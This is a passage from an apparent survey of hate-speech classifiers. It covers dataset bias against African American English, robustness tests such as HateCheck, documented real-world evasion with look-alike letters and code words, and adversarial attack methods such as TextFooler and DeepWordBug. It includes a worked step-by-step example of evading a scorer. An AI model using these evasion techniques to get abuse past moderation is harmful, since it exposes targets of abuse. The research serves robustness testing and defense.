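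The trained classifiers' macro F1 fell to between 0.11 and 0.51 on the other datasets. The network trained on the Davidson tweets scored 0.70 on that dataset, but 0.51 on the refugee tweets, 0.48 on the racist and sexist tweets and 0.11 on the Wikipedia comments. A rule that never flags anything would score about 0.45, 0.41 and 0.47 on the last three, so the network did only slightly better than that rule on the tweets and far worse on Wikipedia. Given the proportion of ordinary comments in the Wikipedia data, a classifier can score as low as 0.11 there only if it flags more than 80% of them.

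Some of this collapse occurs because the two datasets label different things. A personal attack on a Wikipedia editor need not be hate speech, so even a classifier that had learned the Davidson definition perfectly would score lower on the Wikipedia data. The comments are also about four times as long as the tweets. But different definitions can hardly explain why a classifier would flag most ordinary comments.

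In another test, Gröndahl and colleagues used only the Davidson tweets labelled offensive but not hateful. Four of the five classifiers trained on other data classified between 60% and 77% of them as hate speech. The fifth classified only 11% as hate speech, but Gröndahl and colleagues found that this was because its training set was so small that it did not recognise over 40% of the words in a typical tweet. It replaced each of these words with the same "unknown word" marker, which it had learned to associate with harmless text.

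Gröndahl and colleagues did not test the Founta dataset. HateCheck, a set of purpose-written test sentences discussed below, is the closest thing to an out-of-dataset test for a classifier trained on it.

### African American English

Several words these classifiers rely on are common in African American English (AAE). Researchers have therefore asked whether the classifiers flag AAE more often than other English, and if so, whether the sampling, the annotators or the model causes the difference.

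In 2019, Davidson and colleagues compared how classifiers labelled two groups of tweets from an existing collection. An earlier team had used geolocated tweets and US census data to build a language model that estimates how closely a tweet's wording matches that of different demographic groups. Davidson's team used these estimates to select 1.1 million "black-aligned" tweets, from users whose language on average matched the black model by at least 80%, and 14.5 million "white-aligned" tweets chosen in the same way. They then drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 tweets from each group and recorded the average share of tweets that each classifier assigned to each class.

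| Training data | Predicted label | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Hateful | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Davidson | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Founta | Hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| Founta | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

Classifiers trained on the other three datasets also flagged black-aligned tweets for sexism or harassment 1.4 to 2.0 times as often as white-aligned tweets. The only label applied more often to white-aligned tweets was "racism" in one dataset, and the classifier gave it to well under 1% of either group.

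These figures can't show how many of the flags were wrong, because nobody had labelled the tweets for abuse. In theory, the black-aligned tweets might have contained more of it, though the researchers expected more racist speech in the white-aligned tweets. The rates also look too high for both groups. The Founta-trained classifier called 14% of white-aligned tweets and 29% of black-aligned tweets hateful or abusive, whereas Founta and colleagues had estimated that at most 3% of tweets were abusive in any way.

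The test with the two single words checked whether a difference in vocabulary alone explains the gap. The reclaimed term occurs in 2.25% of black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones, and the sexist insult in 1.7% and 0.5%. Even if the classifiers flagged every tweet with either word, the gap would be only about 3.5 percentage points. The actual gap in flagged tweets is about 14 points for the Davidson-trained classifier and 15 for the Founta-trained one, so these two words explain a quarter of it at most. Among tweets that all contained the same word, the differences mostly shrank and sometimes reversed. The Davidson-trained classifier was somewhat more likely to label tweets with the reclaimed term hateful if they were white-aligned than if they were black-aligned. Among tweets with the sexist insult, however, the Founta-trained classifier labelled 7.4% of black-aligned tweets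 hateful and 2.7% of white-aligned ones.

Since the same simple method produced a gap on all five datasets, the data are a more likely source than a quirk of the model. The study suggests that both the sampling and the annotators may contribute, but it doesn't separate their effects. Some Hatebase terms that are common in AAE are also common on Twitter, so a search for Hatebase terms returns a lot of AAE.

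In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap et al. (2019) found that markers of AAE correlate with toxicity labels in widely used datasets, including these two. Models trained on the data reproduced the pattern, and were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in AAE or written by self-identified African Americans. In an experiment, annotators who were told that a tweet was in AAE were significantly less likely to call it offensive. Only the information given to the annotators changed, so the result is good evidence that unfamiliarity with the dialect affects labels. It does not establish how many of the existing Davidson or Founta labels would change if annotators had this information.

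Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020), in *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, analysed the Founta tweets without training an abuse classifier. They removed spam and duplicates from the larger release, which left 75,023 tweets, 32% of them abusive or hateful. The comparable share of votes in the first version was 24%, so the larger release probably contains more boosted tweets. A topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together, sorted the vocabulary into 30 topics. Most had little to do with dialect or abuse. Two were strongly associated with the abusive label, and one of these, a cursing topic, was also strongly associated with AAE. In an abusive tweet with an 80% estimated probability of being AAE, more than half the content typically came from this topic. But the tweets that best represented the topic included casual complaints and remarks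 about other people's behaviour that were not clearly meant as abuse.

This shows that the association is present in the labelled data before any classifier is trained. But it doesn't show whether the annotators misjudged the tweets or the boosting brought in an unrepresentative selection of AAE, because the released file doesn't mark the boosted tweets. Davidson and Bhattacharya also caution that the software used to estimate dialect may rely on the same words as the annotators did, which would exaggerate the association. The same caution applies to the other studies that use this software.

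Maronikolakis and colleagues counted the labels by estimated dialect. In the Davidson dataset, only 3% of tweets in African American English (AAE) are labeled "neither", compared with 52% of tweets in Standard American English. In the Founta dataset, the figures for "normal" are 13% and 81%. The Davidson dataset has about 8,100 AAE tweets, so a classifier is trained on only about 230 AAE tweets labeled "neither". Sampling alone could produce much of this imbalance, even with perfect annotators, because everyday AAE tweets without a listed term could not enter the dataset.

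They also tried to correct the problem by training BERT on equal numbers of AAE and Standard American English tweets, but the share of AAE tweets that BERT labelled offensive went from 94% to 95%. They think biased annotation may be the reason. But they kept the same mix of labels within each dialect, so the balanced set still contained hardly any harmless AAE tweets. A better test would have added harmless AAE tweets from outside the dataset.

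### Negation, reclaimed terms and topic words

Researchers can find out which cues a classifier uses by changing one thing in a sentence and checking whether the prediction changes as it should. *HATECHECK* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) contains 3,728 short test cases for this purpose, based on a review of earlier research and interviews with 21 people who work on online hate at non-profit organisations. The cases cover 29 functions, such as recognising a threat or not flagging a reclaimed slur. Many of the harmless cases differ from a hateful one by only a word or two. For every case, at least four of five trained annotators agreed with the intended label.

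Röttger and colleagues fine-tuned one BERT model on the Davidson dataset and another on the larger Founta release to separate hateful tweets from all others. On held-out tweets from their own datasets, the models had macro F1 scores of 0.71 and 0.70. They labelled 63.2% and 60.2% of HateCheck cases correctly, whereas labelling every case hateful would get 68.8% right. HateCheck is deliberately hard and unlike a normal stream of tweets, so its individual tests are more informative than the overall score.

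| What the sentences do | Correct label | Davidson-trained, correct | Founta-trained, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Express hatred of a group outright | Hateful | 88.6% | 90.7% |
| Use a slur to express hate | Hateful | 60.4% | 41.0% |
| Use a reclaimed slur | Not hateful | 39.5% | 33.3% |
| Negate a hateful statement | Not hateful | 12.8% | 12.0% |
| Quote hate to denounce it | Not hateful | 26.6% | 32.9% |
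| Mention a group neutrally | Not hateful | 20.6% | 58.7% |
| Swear without hate | Not hateful | 99.0% | 100% |
| Express hate with spaces between letters | Hateful | 43.9% | 37.6% |
| Express hate with digits in place of letters | Hateful | 48.0% | 43.9% |

The Davidson-trained model flagged about 60% of the hateful uses of slurs and about 60% of the reclaimed uses, so it seems to have made no distinction between them, though the two tests use different sentences and not all the same slurs. Its accuracy on reclaimed terms depended almost entirely on the term. It got every case right for one word, nearly 90% for another, and none for three others. The Founta-trained model got every case wrong for the word on which the Davidson-trained model scored nearly 90%. Both models evidently learned to classify uses by the word itself, and how they classified each word depended on the training dataset.

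The near-perfect result on swearing fits this explanation. Both training sets contain many profane tweets that count as "not hateful" under this division of the labels, so the models were trained on many examples in which swearing alone isn't hate. *TCAB* puts the same offensive tweets in the toxic class, so its classifiers probably learned to treat swearing as a sign of toxicity.

When Röttger and colleagues tested Perspective in December 2020, it recognised 89.5% of the hateful cases but got only 3.8% of the negated ones right, so trouble with negation isn't limited to these two datasets. They warn that HateCheck gives only indirect evidence of why a model fails, since the cause may be gaps in the training data or a limit of the model. But their two BERT models had the same architecture and still differed, for example on neutral mentions of groups, which suggests that the data matter a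 good deal.

Calabrese, Bevilacqua and colleagues, in *AAA*, built harder test cases out of a dataset's own tweets. For the Davidson dataset they combined hateful and offensive tweets into one abusive class, as *TCAB* does, so their results are closer to the victim classifiers in most of the attack research. They made four kinds of change:

- They put an abusive tweet in quotation marks inside a sentence that rejects it or merely reports it, using 317 templates from real tweets.
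- They added one to five hashtags to a harmless tweet. The hashtags were words that predict the abusive class in the training data, after a filter had removed those in a lexicon of hurtful words.
- They joined an abusive tweet to a harmless one.
- They added hashtags that predict the harmless class to an abusive tweet.

The table gives the share of correct predictions for a simple linear classifier that uses word counts and for BERT.

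| Test tweets | Correct label | Word counts | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, unchanged | Harmless | 88.7% | 89.5% |
| Abusive tweet quoted in a harmless one | Harmless | 9.7% | 4.1% |
| Harmless, with abuse-related hashtags | Harmless | 51.8% | 41.5% |
| Abusive, unchanged | Abusive | 92.4% | 97.0% |
| Abusive tweet joined to a harmless one | Abusive | 79.1% | 96.9% |
| Abusive, with harmless hashtags | Abusive | 54.0% | 95.6% |

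BERT recognised that a tweet was only quoting abuse just 4.1% of the time. That score is a little harsh, because these tweets still contain the offensive words, and some moderators would want to see them. The hashtag result is harder to excuse, because adding a few topical words, most of them inoffensive, made BERT flag more than half of the harmless tweets. The filter missed some offensive words, but when three people reviewed 100 tweets with added hashtags from another dataset, they all agreed that 87 were still harmless. The filter's errors are therefore too few to explain why BERT's accuracy on harmless tweets fell from 89.5% to 41.5%.

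Calabrese and colleagues also tested a version of BERT whose training reduced the influence of 25 names of groups, such as "gay" and "black". On the Davidson dataset, it did worse than ordinary BERT on harmless tweets. It classified 73.9% of them correctly before any change and 26.9% with the abuse-related hashtags added. They suspect that the model relied on other words in place of the group names.

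### From false alarms to evasion

A classifier that relies on a few words can miss abusive tweets and flag harmless ones. For example, a logistic regression might have a constant b of −2, with one listed term adding 4 to z and the rest of an abusive sentence adding 0.5. The threshold is a score of 0.5, which corresponds to z = 0.

| Text | z | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive, with the term | 2.5 | 0.92 | Flagged |
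| Harmless, with the term | 2.0 | 0.88 | Flagged |
| Abusive, with the term misspelt | −1.5 | 0.18 | Passed |

The term's large weight causes the false alarm in the second row. It also makes the evasion in the third row easy, because the classifier gives the other words too little weight to flag the abusive sentence without the term. If the same total weight were spread over ten words, a harmless use of one would not trigger a flag, and an attacker would have to disguise several.

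Researchers have measured both kinds of error in classifiers trained on these tweets. In HateCheck, the same BERT models that flagged seven out of eight negated statements also missed more than half of the hateful sentences with spaces between the letters. It is an inference that one causes the other. Spaces break up every word they touch, including words that have little effect on the prediction, so the misses don't prove that a few hidden cue words were responsible. A network in Gröndahl's study shows one way that hiding a cue word can cause a miss, because it treated unknown words as harmless and a misspelt slur would be an unknown word. BERT splits unfamiliar words into smaller pieces, so it need not fail in exactly this way. A direct test would train two classifiers that differ only in how much they depend on a few words, and then attack both. The altered BERT in *AAA* comes closest,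 but Calabrese and colleagues did not try misspellings on it, and it seems to depend on a different set of cue words instead.

Their results show that a classifier prone to false alarms can still be hard to fool in other ways. BERT did worse than the word-count classifier on harmless tweets with abuse-related hashtags, but harmless hashtags hardly affected its detection of abuse. The word-count classifier missed almost half of the abusive tweets with harmless hashtags. BERT apparently gives abusive cues more weight than harmless ones, perhaps partly because five out of six Davidson tweets are toxic under this division. Adding a few pleasant words to an abusive tweet therefore achieves little against such a model, so an attacker has to change the abusive words.

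## Why are abuse classifiers attractive targets?

Abusers attack classifiers because they want people to read their posts. Researchers attack them because labelled abuse is easy to get and work with, and because people outside the laboratory want to evade these models. An abuser can stop at the first version of a post that gets through, while a researcher has to attack hundreds of texts to find out how often a method works.

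### What an abuser has to gain

Alsmadi and colleagues link the growth of attacks on machine learning to people's increasing reliance on automated decisions and the greater damage attackers can do by influencing them. Abusers have a reason to evade classifiers because hardly anyone reads a post that software removes within seconds, while a post that gets through may reach the person it was meant to hurt.

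The writer also has practical advantages. Gröndahl and colleagues assume an adversary who can change any part of the text but can't look inside the model, which describes anyone with an account. The writer can often see whether the post stayed up, and can try again if it didn't. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of abusive posts, and each new version of a post has an independent 10% chance of getting through. The chance that at least one of n versions gets through is

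1 − 0.9^n

which is 65% for ten versions and 88% for twenty. Real versions are not independent. They share most of their words, so a classifier that blocks one will probably block the next, but a writer who learns from each failure will do better than chance. The platform can also limit n. If it suspends an account after three removals, the chance falls to 27%.

An attacker can avoid those failures by practising on a stand-in, a classifier trained to resemble the platform's. The Davidson tweets are in a public repository, and anyone can download a pretrained model such as BERT for free and fine-tune it on them. The attacker can then test as many versions of a message as necessary on the stand-in and post only one that passed. Asthana and colleagues argue that shared pretrained models and standard architectures have increased the risk of attack by making classifiers more alike. *Identifying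 Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (Xie, Brophy and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work which found that texts made to fool transformers, the family that includes BERT, are also the best at fooling older kinds of network, but that the reverse does not hold.

Testing attacks on a substitute model can still mislead an attacker, who doesn't know the platform's training data or threshold. In HateCheck, two BERT models with the same architecture treated the same reclaimed word in opposite ways because one was trained on the Davidson tweets and the other on the Founta tweets. Platforms also update their models. In 2018, Gröndahl and colleagues retried nine altered sentences that had fooled Perspective a year earlier, and found that the sentences' toxicity scores had risen from between 0.02 and 0.20 to between 0.38 and 0.94.

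### Harmless words can hide hateful ones

Adding a hateful sentence to a harmless text makes the whole text hateful, but adding harmless sentences to a hateful text need not make it harmless. Gröndahl and colleagues point out that many classifiers instead treat every word as evidence for one class or the other. This helps attackers, who can add harmless words to a hateful text to make the classifier more likely to label it harmless.

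In the logistic regression example from the previous section, an abusive text with the listed term had z = 2.5 and a score of 0.92. If the writer leaves the insult unchanged and appends 30 everyday words that each lower z by 0.1, z falls to −0.5 and the score to 0.38, which is below the threshold of 0.5.

Gröndahl and colleagues tested this by adding 10 to 50 random words to the end of each hateful test text. They took the words either from a list of the most common English words or from the harmless part of the classifier's training data. The second method requires the attacker to know or guess something about that data. The table gives F1 for the hateful class.

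| Classifier and training data | No added words | Common English words | Words from harmless training texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on characters, Wikipedia comments | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Neural network, racist and sexist tweets | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Neural network, Davidson tweets, two labels | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Logistic regression on words, Davidson tweets, three labels | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

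Common English words did nearly as much damage as words from the training data in most of these cases, so an attacker needs little inside knowledge. The last classifier was barely affected. Gröndahl and colleagues attribute this to its labels, because most of its non-hateful training tweets were offensive and everyday words don't suggest an offensive tweet. But the two Davidson classifiers differ in design as well as in labels, so comparing them can't confirm this explanation. These models also date from 2018, and harmless hashtags barely affected the later BERT model in *AAA*.

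The asymmetry applies to unrelated words but not to every addition. Putting "It is wrong to say that" in front of a hateful statement turns it into a rejection of hate. HateCheck showed that classifiers often miss such negations. They may therefore still give the text a high score, even though adding random words that don't affect its meaning may lower the score.

### Getting somebody else flagged

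An attacker could also exploit false alarms by getting someone else to post a harmless text that the classifier will flag. Asthana and colleagues left this reverse attack out of *TCAB* because they expected it to be rare, but they give no data on how often it occurs.

Adding one word can be enough to make a classifier score a harmless sentence as abusive. When Gröndahl and colleagues added a swear word to "You are great", Perspective's score rose from 0.03 to 0.82. For "I am so tired", it rose from 0.06 to 0.85. Both scores would have exceeded the Coral comment system's default threshold of 0.8, though neither sentence attacks anybody. A swear word would be a poor way to trick someone into posting text that gets flagged, because they can see it. The hashtags in *AAA* would work better, because most of them look inoffensive.

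Asthana and colleagues are probably right that this is rare. The attacker has to persuade a second person to post particular words, and gains only if the platform then punishes that person. The victim can also appeal, and a human reviewer would see a harmless post. But *TCAB* contains no attacks of this kind, so its success rates don't measure how well such attacks would work.

### What researchers get out of it

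Asthana and colleagues chose abuse detection as their second field for studying attacks on text classifiers because it is more likely to face real adversaries. Film reviews are a common choice for such studies, but hardly anyone has a reason to write a review that readers find negative and a classifier labels positive.

Public datasets also make abuse classifiers attractive targets. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) attack classifiers trained on the Davidson tweets, toxic comments from a Kaggle competition and Wikipedia comments. *TCAB* uses the Davidson tweets, Wikipedia comments and comments from news sites. Using the same few datasets makes results easier to compare, but a quirk of the Davidson tweets can affect several studies.

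Because tweets are short, attacking them takes fewer queries than attacking longer texts. A program that deletes each word in turn to find the important ones needs about 20 queries for a typical tweet in the Davidson dataset, but more than 1,000 for a text of more than 1,000 words. Asthana and colleagues allowed 500 queries per text, and five of their attack methods failed on texts of more than 1,000 words, probably in part because of this limit.

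Small edits are also less likely to change the correct label of an abusive text than that of a review. Asthana and colleagues had five crowdworkers rate each of 5,581 altered texts for toxicity or sentiment on a five-point scale, and took the median. The ratings matched the original label for about 81% of the texts from each abuse dataset, compared with between 48% and 52% for the sentiment datasets. This is probably because a review's sentiment can depend on one adjective, as when a program replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic", whereas an abusive tweet often remains hostile after one word has changed. But the abuse labels were also easier to preserve, because the abuse attacks all started from toxic texts and any rating above the midpoint counted as a match, while one of the sentiment datasets had three labels.

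### Disguised abuse in real posts

Le and colleagues collected the largest set of respelled words, with over 600,000 spellings. They searched more than 18 million sentences from nine datasets for words that sound like a known word but are spelled differently. Their program, ANTHRO, gives each word a code based on its first letters and the sound of its remaining consonants, and treats look-alikes such as "0" and "o" as the same letter. Two words count as variants if they share a code and differ by only a few characters.

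That number reflects how many ways people respell words, not how often they do so to get past moderation. Le and colleagues chose datasets likely to contain disguised words, and they counted spellings separately even when only the capital letters differed. The program also can't determine why someone used a spelling. People write "diiirty" for emphasis and "republikan" to mock, and some other variants are presumably typing errors.

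In *NoisyHate*, Ye, Le and Lee (2025) built a test set from spellings that people had written and verified, and found that these spellings differ from algorithm-generated ones. Like the ANTHRO collection, the test set is better evidence of what disguised spellings look like than of how common disguised posts are.

Cooper, Surdeanu and Blanco (2023) provide the most direct evidence in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, for which they collected whole tweets as people had posted them. They started with 41 English words that students had ranked as the most offensive. They replaced one letter at a time with a Cyrillic letter that looks the same or similar, which produced 247 search terms, 156 of which returned tweets. In December 2022 they collected 90,788 different tweets from 31,878 authors, the oldest from February 2009.

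Two annotators read a random sample of 700 tweets. They classified 40% as hate speech, most of it against women, and nearly 98% as offensive in some way. More than half of the sample was offensive but not hateful, so the look-alike letters often disguised ordinary swearing or sexual content. The letters also confused Twitter's language-detection software, which labelled only 21% of the sample as English and most of the tweets as Czech, although the annotators found that 92% of the sample was English. If a platform uses such labels to decide which classifier checks a post, a disguised English tweet might go to the wrong one.

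These tweets can't show how common disguise is, because the search found only certain spellings of certain words and missed tweets that Twitter or the people who posted them had already deleted, in some cases over as long as 13 years. Even so, most people who post slurs probably don't disguise them. Cooper and colleagues cite a survey that found an average of 419,000 slurs against women on Twitter every day, more than four times the total number of tweets they collected from nearly 14 years.

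Writers of hateful posts may not have needed to disguise them. According to a 2016 report cited in *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media* (2017), Twitter removed only about 22% of antisemitic content. A writer has little reason to disguise a post that will probably stay up, so stricter moderation could well lead to more disguise.

### Do real evaders use algorithms?

Asthana and colleagues built *TCAB* on the assumption that many attackers will use whatever is most convenient, such as public attack programs. Le and colleagues partly tested this assumption. They had three such programs, TextBugger, VIPER and DeepWordBug, respell offensive words in every way they could, and checked how many of the spellings people had really written. For Reddit, they counted a spelling only if at least 50 people had used it. TextBugger mostly imitates typing errors, while they describe VIPER and DeepWordBug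 as replacing letters with accented or look-alike characters.

| Program | Spellings found on Reddit | Spellings found in news comments |
|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 51.6% (126 of 244) | 7.1% |
| VIPER | 3.2% (1 of 31) | 0.13% |
| DeepWordBug | 0% (0 of 31) | 0.27% |
| ANTHRO | 82.4% (266 of 323) | 55.7% |

ANTHRO's lead is expected because it takes its spellings from real texts. The low figures for VIPER and DeepWordBug don't show whether people use these programs widely, because a program that produces a different spelling each time would rarely produce one that 50 people share. TextBugger's higher figure isn't evidence that people use it, because people make the same typing errors on their own.

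Many of the users who posted the Cyrillic tweets probably used a converter that replaces letters throughout a text, or copied text from someone who had. The tweets contain an average of about 17 non-Latin characters each, far more than anyone needs to hide one word. *The Lies Characters Tell* (Cooper, Blanco and Surdeanu, 2025) found 2,433 disguised spellings of 982 different words in a sample of 1,000 of these tweets, so users had altered many words besides the 41 on the search list. Few people would type all that by hand. Such a converter is simpler than the attack programs in most of the research, which query a classifier. The supply of look-alike characters was also growing, as the paper found some that were new to the collection in every year from 2009 to 2022.

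This matters for how researchers simulate evasion. In *Analyzing the Real Vulnerability of Hate Speech Detection Systems*, Aggarwal and Zesch (2022) warn that changing every word of a text probably overestimates the danger, while changing single words without choosing them for their importance probably underestimates it. Their warning is reasonable for writers who disguise only the insult, but changing many words at once simulates the writers in the Cyrillic collection more realistically.

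Other evaders change the vocabulary instead of the spelling. *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media* describes Twitter users who used ordinary words as code for the names of communities. A spell checker would not catch these substitutions, and a word list that included the code words would flag everyone who used them in their normal sense. People with different motives use similar methods. *Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny* (2022) recounts how political activists in China got past keyword filters on the social network Weibo by replacing censored words with others that sound the same.

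Unlike a misspelling, a code works only if readers already know it, so it works well among people who share the hatred but less well as an insult to a stranger, who may not understand it. None of these studies measures what share of evasion consists of codes, respellings or the output of attack programs. People can produce nearly all the documented evasions by hand or with a simple converter, so success rates for attack programs show what a determined attacker could do, but may be poor evidence of what most evaders do now.

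### What evasion doesn't hide

The platform can still see which account sent a post that evades the classifier. Xie and colleagues suggest that if many accounts use the same attack, the platform may reasonably suspect a coordinated group of bots. It can also treat the source of an attack as malicious instead of judging each text on its own. These measures limit anyone who wants to send thousands of disguised messages, but they do much less against someone who sends only one or doesn't mind losing the account.

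Readers who recognise disguised abuse can also report it, and abusers can't fully prevent this because they need the target to understand the message. But a report comes only after somebody has read the post, and the review takes time. On Bluesky, the labels that probably involved people took hours or days, which is long enough for a writer who wants to hurt one person. If everyone in a group approves of the post, there may be no report at all, and the classifier is then the only check.

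## How does an attack find a text that the classifier lets through?

An attack program can't try every combination of changes to an abusive text. If each word of a 20-word tweet has ten possible substitutes, there are 11^20 versions, or about 7 × 10^20. Published attacks differ mainly in how they narrow the search.

### The four parts of an attack

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, the paper that introduced the attack library of that name, build every attack from four parts:

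- The goal function checks the classifier's output and determines whether the attack has succeeded.
- The transformation produces candidate changes, such as misspellings or synonyms.
- The constraints reject candidates that differ too much from the original.
- The search method chooses which of the remaining candidates to submit and which to keep.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier assigns any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it assigns a particular one. With two labels, this makes no difference. With the three Davidson labels, an untargeted attack on a hateful tweet succeeds if the classifier labels it offensive, even though a platform might remove offensive tweets as well.

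An attack's parts are interchangeable. Half of the library's 16 ready-made attacks, including TextFooler, BAE and DeepWordBug, use the same search method, so these three differ in their transformations and constraints. None of the 16 changes stop words, which are very common words such as "the".

Zeng, Qi and colleagues (2020) present a second library, *OpenAttack*, with 15 attacks. They chose a looser structure because attacks that paraphrase a whole sentence don't fit the four-part scheme well. Researchers often use both libraries. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024), a competition entry that combined several attacks, considered methods from each. Eight of the twelve attacks in *TCAB* come from TextAttack and four from OpenAttack. Xie and colleagues chose these twelve partly for practical reasons, because only they, out of the 29 on offer, fooled the classifiers consistently without crashing.

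The same attack name can refer to different methods. *TCAB* includes two versions of TextBugger. The OpenAttack version uses gradients and changes both words and letters, while the TextAttack version uses only the model's outputs and changes letters.

### Greedy search by word importance

The most common search method first finds the words that most affect the classifier's output, then changes them one at a time. It is called greedy because it makes the best available change at each step and never undoes an earlier one. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) uses this method in TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms.

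Let X be a text that the classifier correctly gives the label Y, and let F_Y(X) be its score for that label. The program deletes each word wᵢ in turn and records how far the score falls:

I(wᵢ) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without wᵢ)

If deleting the word flips the label to some other label Z, Jin and colleagues add the rise in the score for Z:

I(wᵢ) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without wᵢ)] + [F_Z(X without wᵢ) − F_Z(X)]

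With two labels whose scores add up to 1, the brackets are equal, so the word's importance doubles. The ranking stays the same, because a deletion that flips the label has already lowered the score more than any deletion that doesn't. The extra term can change the ranking only when there are three or more labels.

Suppose a logistic scorer with a threshold of 0.5 rates the sentence "your report is useless rubbish". It gives "useless" a weight of 1.6, "rubbish" a weight of 2.0 and the other words 0, with a constant of −1.5. That makes z = 1.6 + 2.0 − 1.5 = 2.1 and the score 0.89, so the scorer flags the sentence. The attacker can't see the weights, but five deletions reveal which words matter:

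| Deleted word | Score without it | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| your | 0.89 | 0 |
| report | 0.89 | 0 |
| is | 0.89 | 0 |
| useless | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| rubbish | 0.52 | 0.37 |

The program first replaces "rubbish" with "nonsense", which has a weight of 0.4, and the score drops to 0.62. The scorer still flags the sentence, so the program keeps the change and replaces "useless" with "unhelpful", which has a weight of 0.5. The score drops to 0.35, and "your report is unhelpful nonsense" passes. The attack took eight queries: one for the original, five for the deletions and two for the substitutes. With a threshold of 0.7, the first substitute would have been enough.

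A real attack needs more queries because it tries many substitutes for each word. TextFooler takes up to 50 of the nearest synonyms and discards those that are a different part of speech. It then discards any that change the sentence's meaning too much, as measured by a sentence encoder, a model that turns sentences into lists of numbers that can be compared. If any remaining candidate flips the label, TextFooler picks the one closest in meaning to the original. If none does, it keeps the candidate that lowers the score most and goes on to the next word. On film reviews averaging 20 words, it used 166 queries per text against BERT.

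The attack's success depends mostly on ranking the words by importance. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but picked them at random, BERT still classified 68.3% of film reviews correctly, compared with 11.5% when the program used the ranking. The similarity check makes the attack a little harder, but it removes some bad substitutes. In one review, TextFooler replaced "expressive" with "affective" when the check was on and with "diction" when it was off.

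*Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) introduces DeepWordBug, which can measure a word's importance in other ways. It can replace the word with the marker for unknown words instead of deleting it. It can also compare the score of the text up to and including the word with the score of the text that stops just before it, or make the same comparison working from the end of the text. Working from the end was the most effective on average against a network that processes text word by word, while replacing one token at a time worked best against one that processes characters.

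Greedy search can miss words that duplicate each other. Suppose a scorer flags any sentence that contains "useless" or "rubbish", and a second such word adds nothing to the score. If a sentence contains both, deleting either one leaves the score unchanged, so both get an importance of zero, the same as "your". Deleting a word is also a poor guide to the effect of replacing it if all its acceptable substitutes score nearly as high.

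### The main families of attack

The next table compares eight attacks. The access column follows Zeng and colleagues, except for Pruthi, which their library doesn't include. The limits come mainly from the *TCAB* and TextAttack papers. The last column gives the average number of queries when Zeng and colleagues attacked a BERT model on short film reviews.

| Attack | What it changes | What it needs from the victim classifier | Limit on the change | Queries |
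|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | Letters | Scores | Number of edits | 22 |
| Pruthi | Inner letters of longer words | Scores, or only labels for a single edit | Word length, number of words | not tested |
| TextFooler | Words, to synonyms | Scores | Word meaning, part of speech, sentence similarity | 131 |
| BAE | Words, to others that fit the context | Scores | Sentence similarity | 103 |
| Genetic | Words, to synonyms | Scores | Share of words changed, word meaning, fluency | 242 |
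| PSO | Words, to others that share units of meaning | Scores | Shared units of meaning only | 178 |
| HotFlip | Letters or words | Gradients | Number of words, word meaning, part of speech | 105 |
| VIPER | Letters, to look-alikes | Nothing | Visual similarity | 3 |

Asthana and colleagues classify DeepWordBug and Genetic as attacks that need partial knowledge of the model, but Zeng and colleagues list both as needing only the model's scores. Gao and colleagues also describe DeepWordBug as a black-box attack.

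Only four of the 15 attacks in OpenAttack work without the classifier's scores or gradients, so someone who can only see whether a post stayed up can't run the other 11 directly on a platform. Two of the four need the classifier's labels, and the other two need no information from it. All four except VIPER rewrite whole sentences.

Asthana and colleagues show how several attacks changed the same film review, which calls a film part comedy and part drama and ends "nevertheless dissatisfied with the movie as a whole". Each altered version made an XLNet classifier label the review positive.

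| Attack | Changes |
|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | "winds" → "wirnds", "neither" → "enither", "dissatisfied" → "dissatAsfied" |
| Pruthi | "nevertheless" → "neverthelwss" |
| TextFooler | "winds" → "gusty", "dissatisfied" → "incensed" |
| BAE | "dissatisfied" → "satisfied" |
| PSO | "dissatisfied" → "dazzling" |
| Genetic | Eight words, including "drama" → "theatrical" and "amused" → "tickled", but not "dissatisfied" |

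#### Character edits

DeepWordBug edits the words it has ranked highest by swapping two neighbouring letters, or by replacing, deleting or inserting one. The originally published version keeps editing until it reaches its edit limit, without checking whether the label has already changed.

The Pruthi attack comes from *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019). It tries every permitted one-letter edit, without ranking the words first, until one flips the label. If none does, it keeps the edit that lowered the score most and tries a second edit in another word. This explains why it misspelled "nevertheless", a word that a person would be unlikely to pick as the important one in that review.

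These edits usually preserve the meaning, but they are easy to notice. TextAttack's documentation mentions concerns that a spell checker could undo them quite effectively. An edit can also produce a different real word. In one Wikipedia comment, TextBugger deleted a letter from an insult and produced "moon", which a spell checker would accept and some readers might not recognise as an insult.

#### Word substitution

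Jin and colleagues describe three kinds of error in TextFooler's output. It can choose a synonym for the wrong sense of a word, as when it replaced "shows" with "testify" in a sentence about a man showing another man ransom money. This probably also happened to "winds up" in the review above, where TextFooler apparently replaced "winds" as if it meant moving air. TextFooler can also break the grammar, as when it changed "biking" to "motorcycle", or alter a detail that matters for the task, as when it changed "kid" to "girl" in a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

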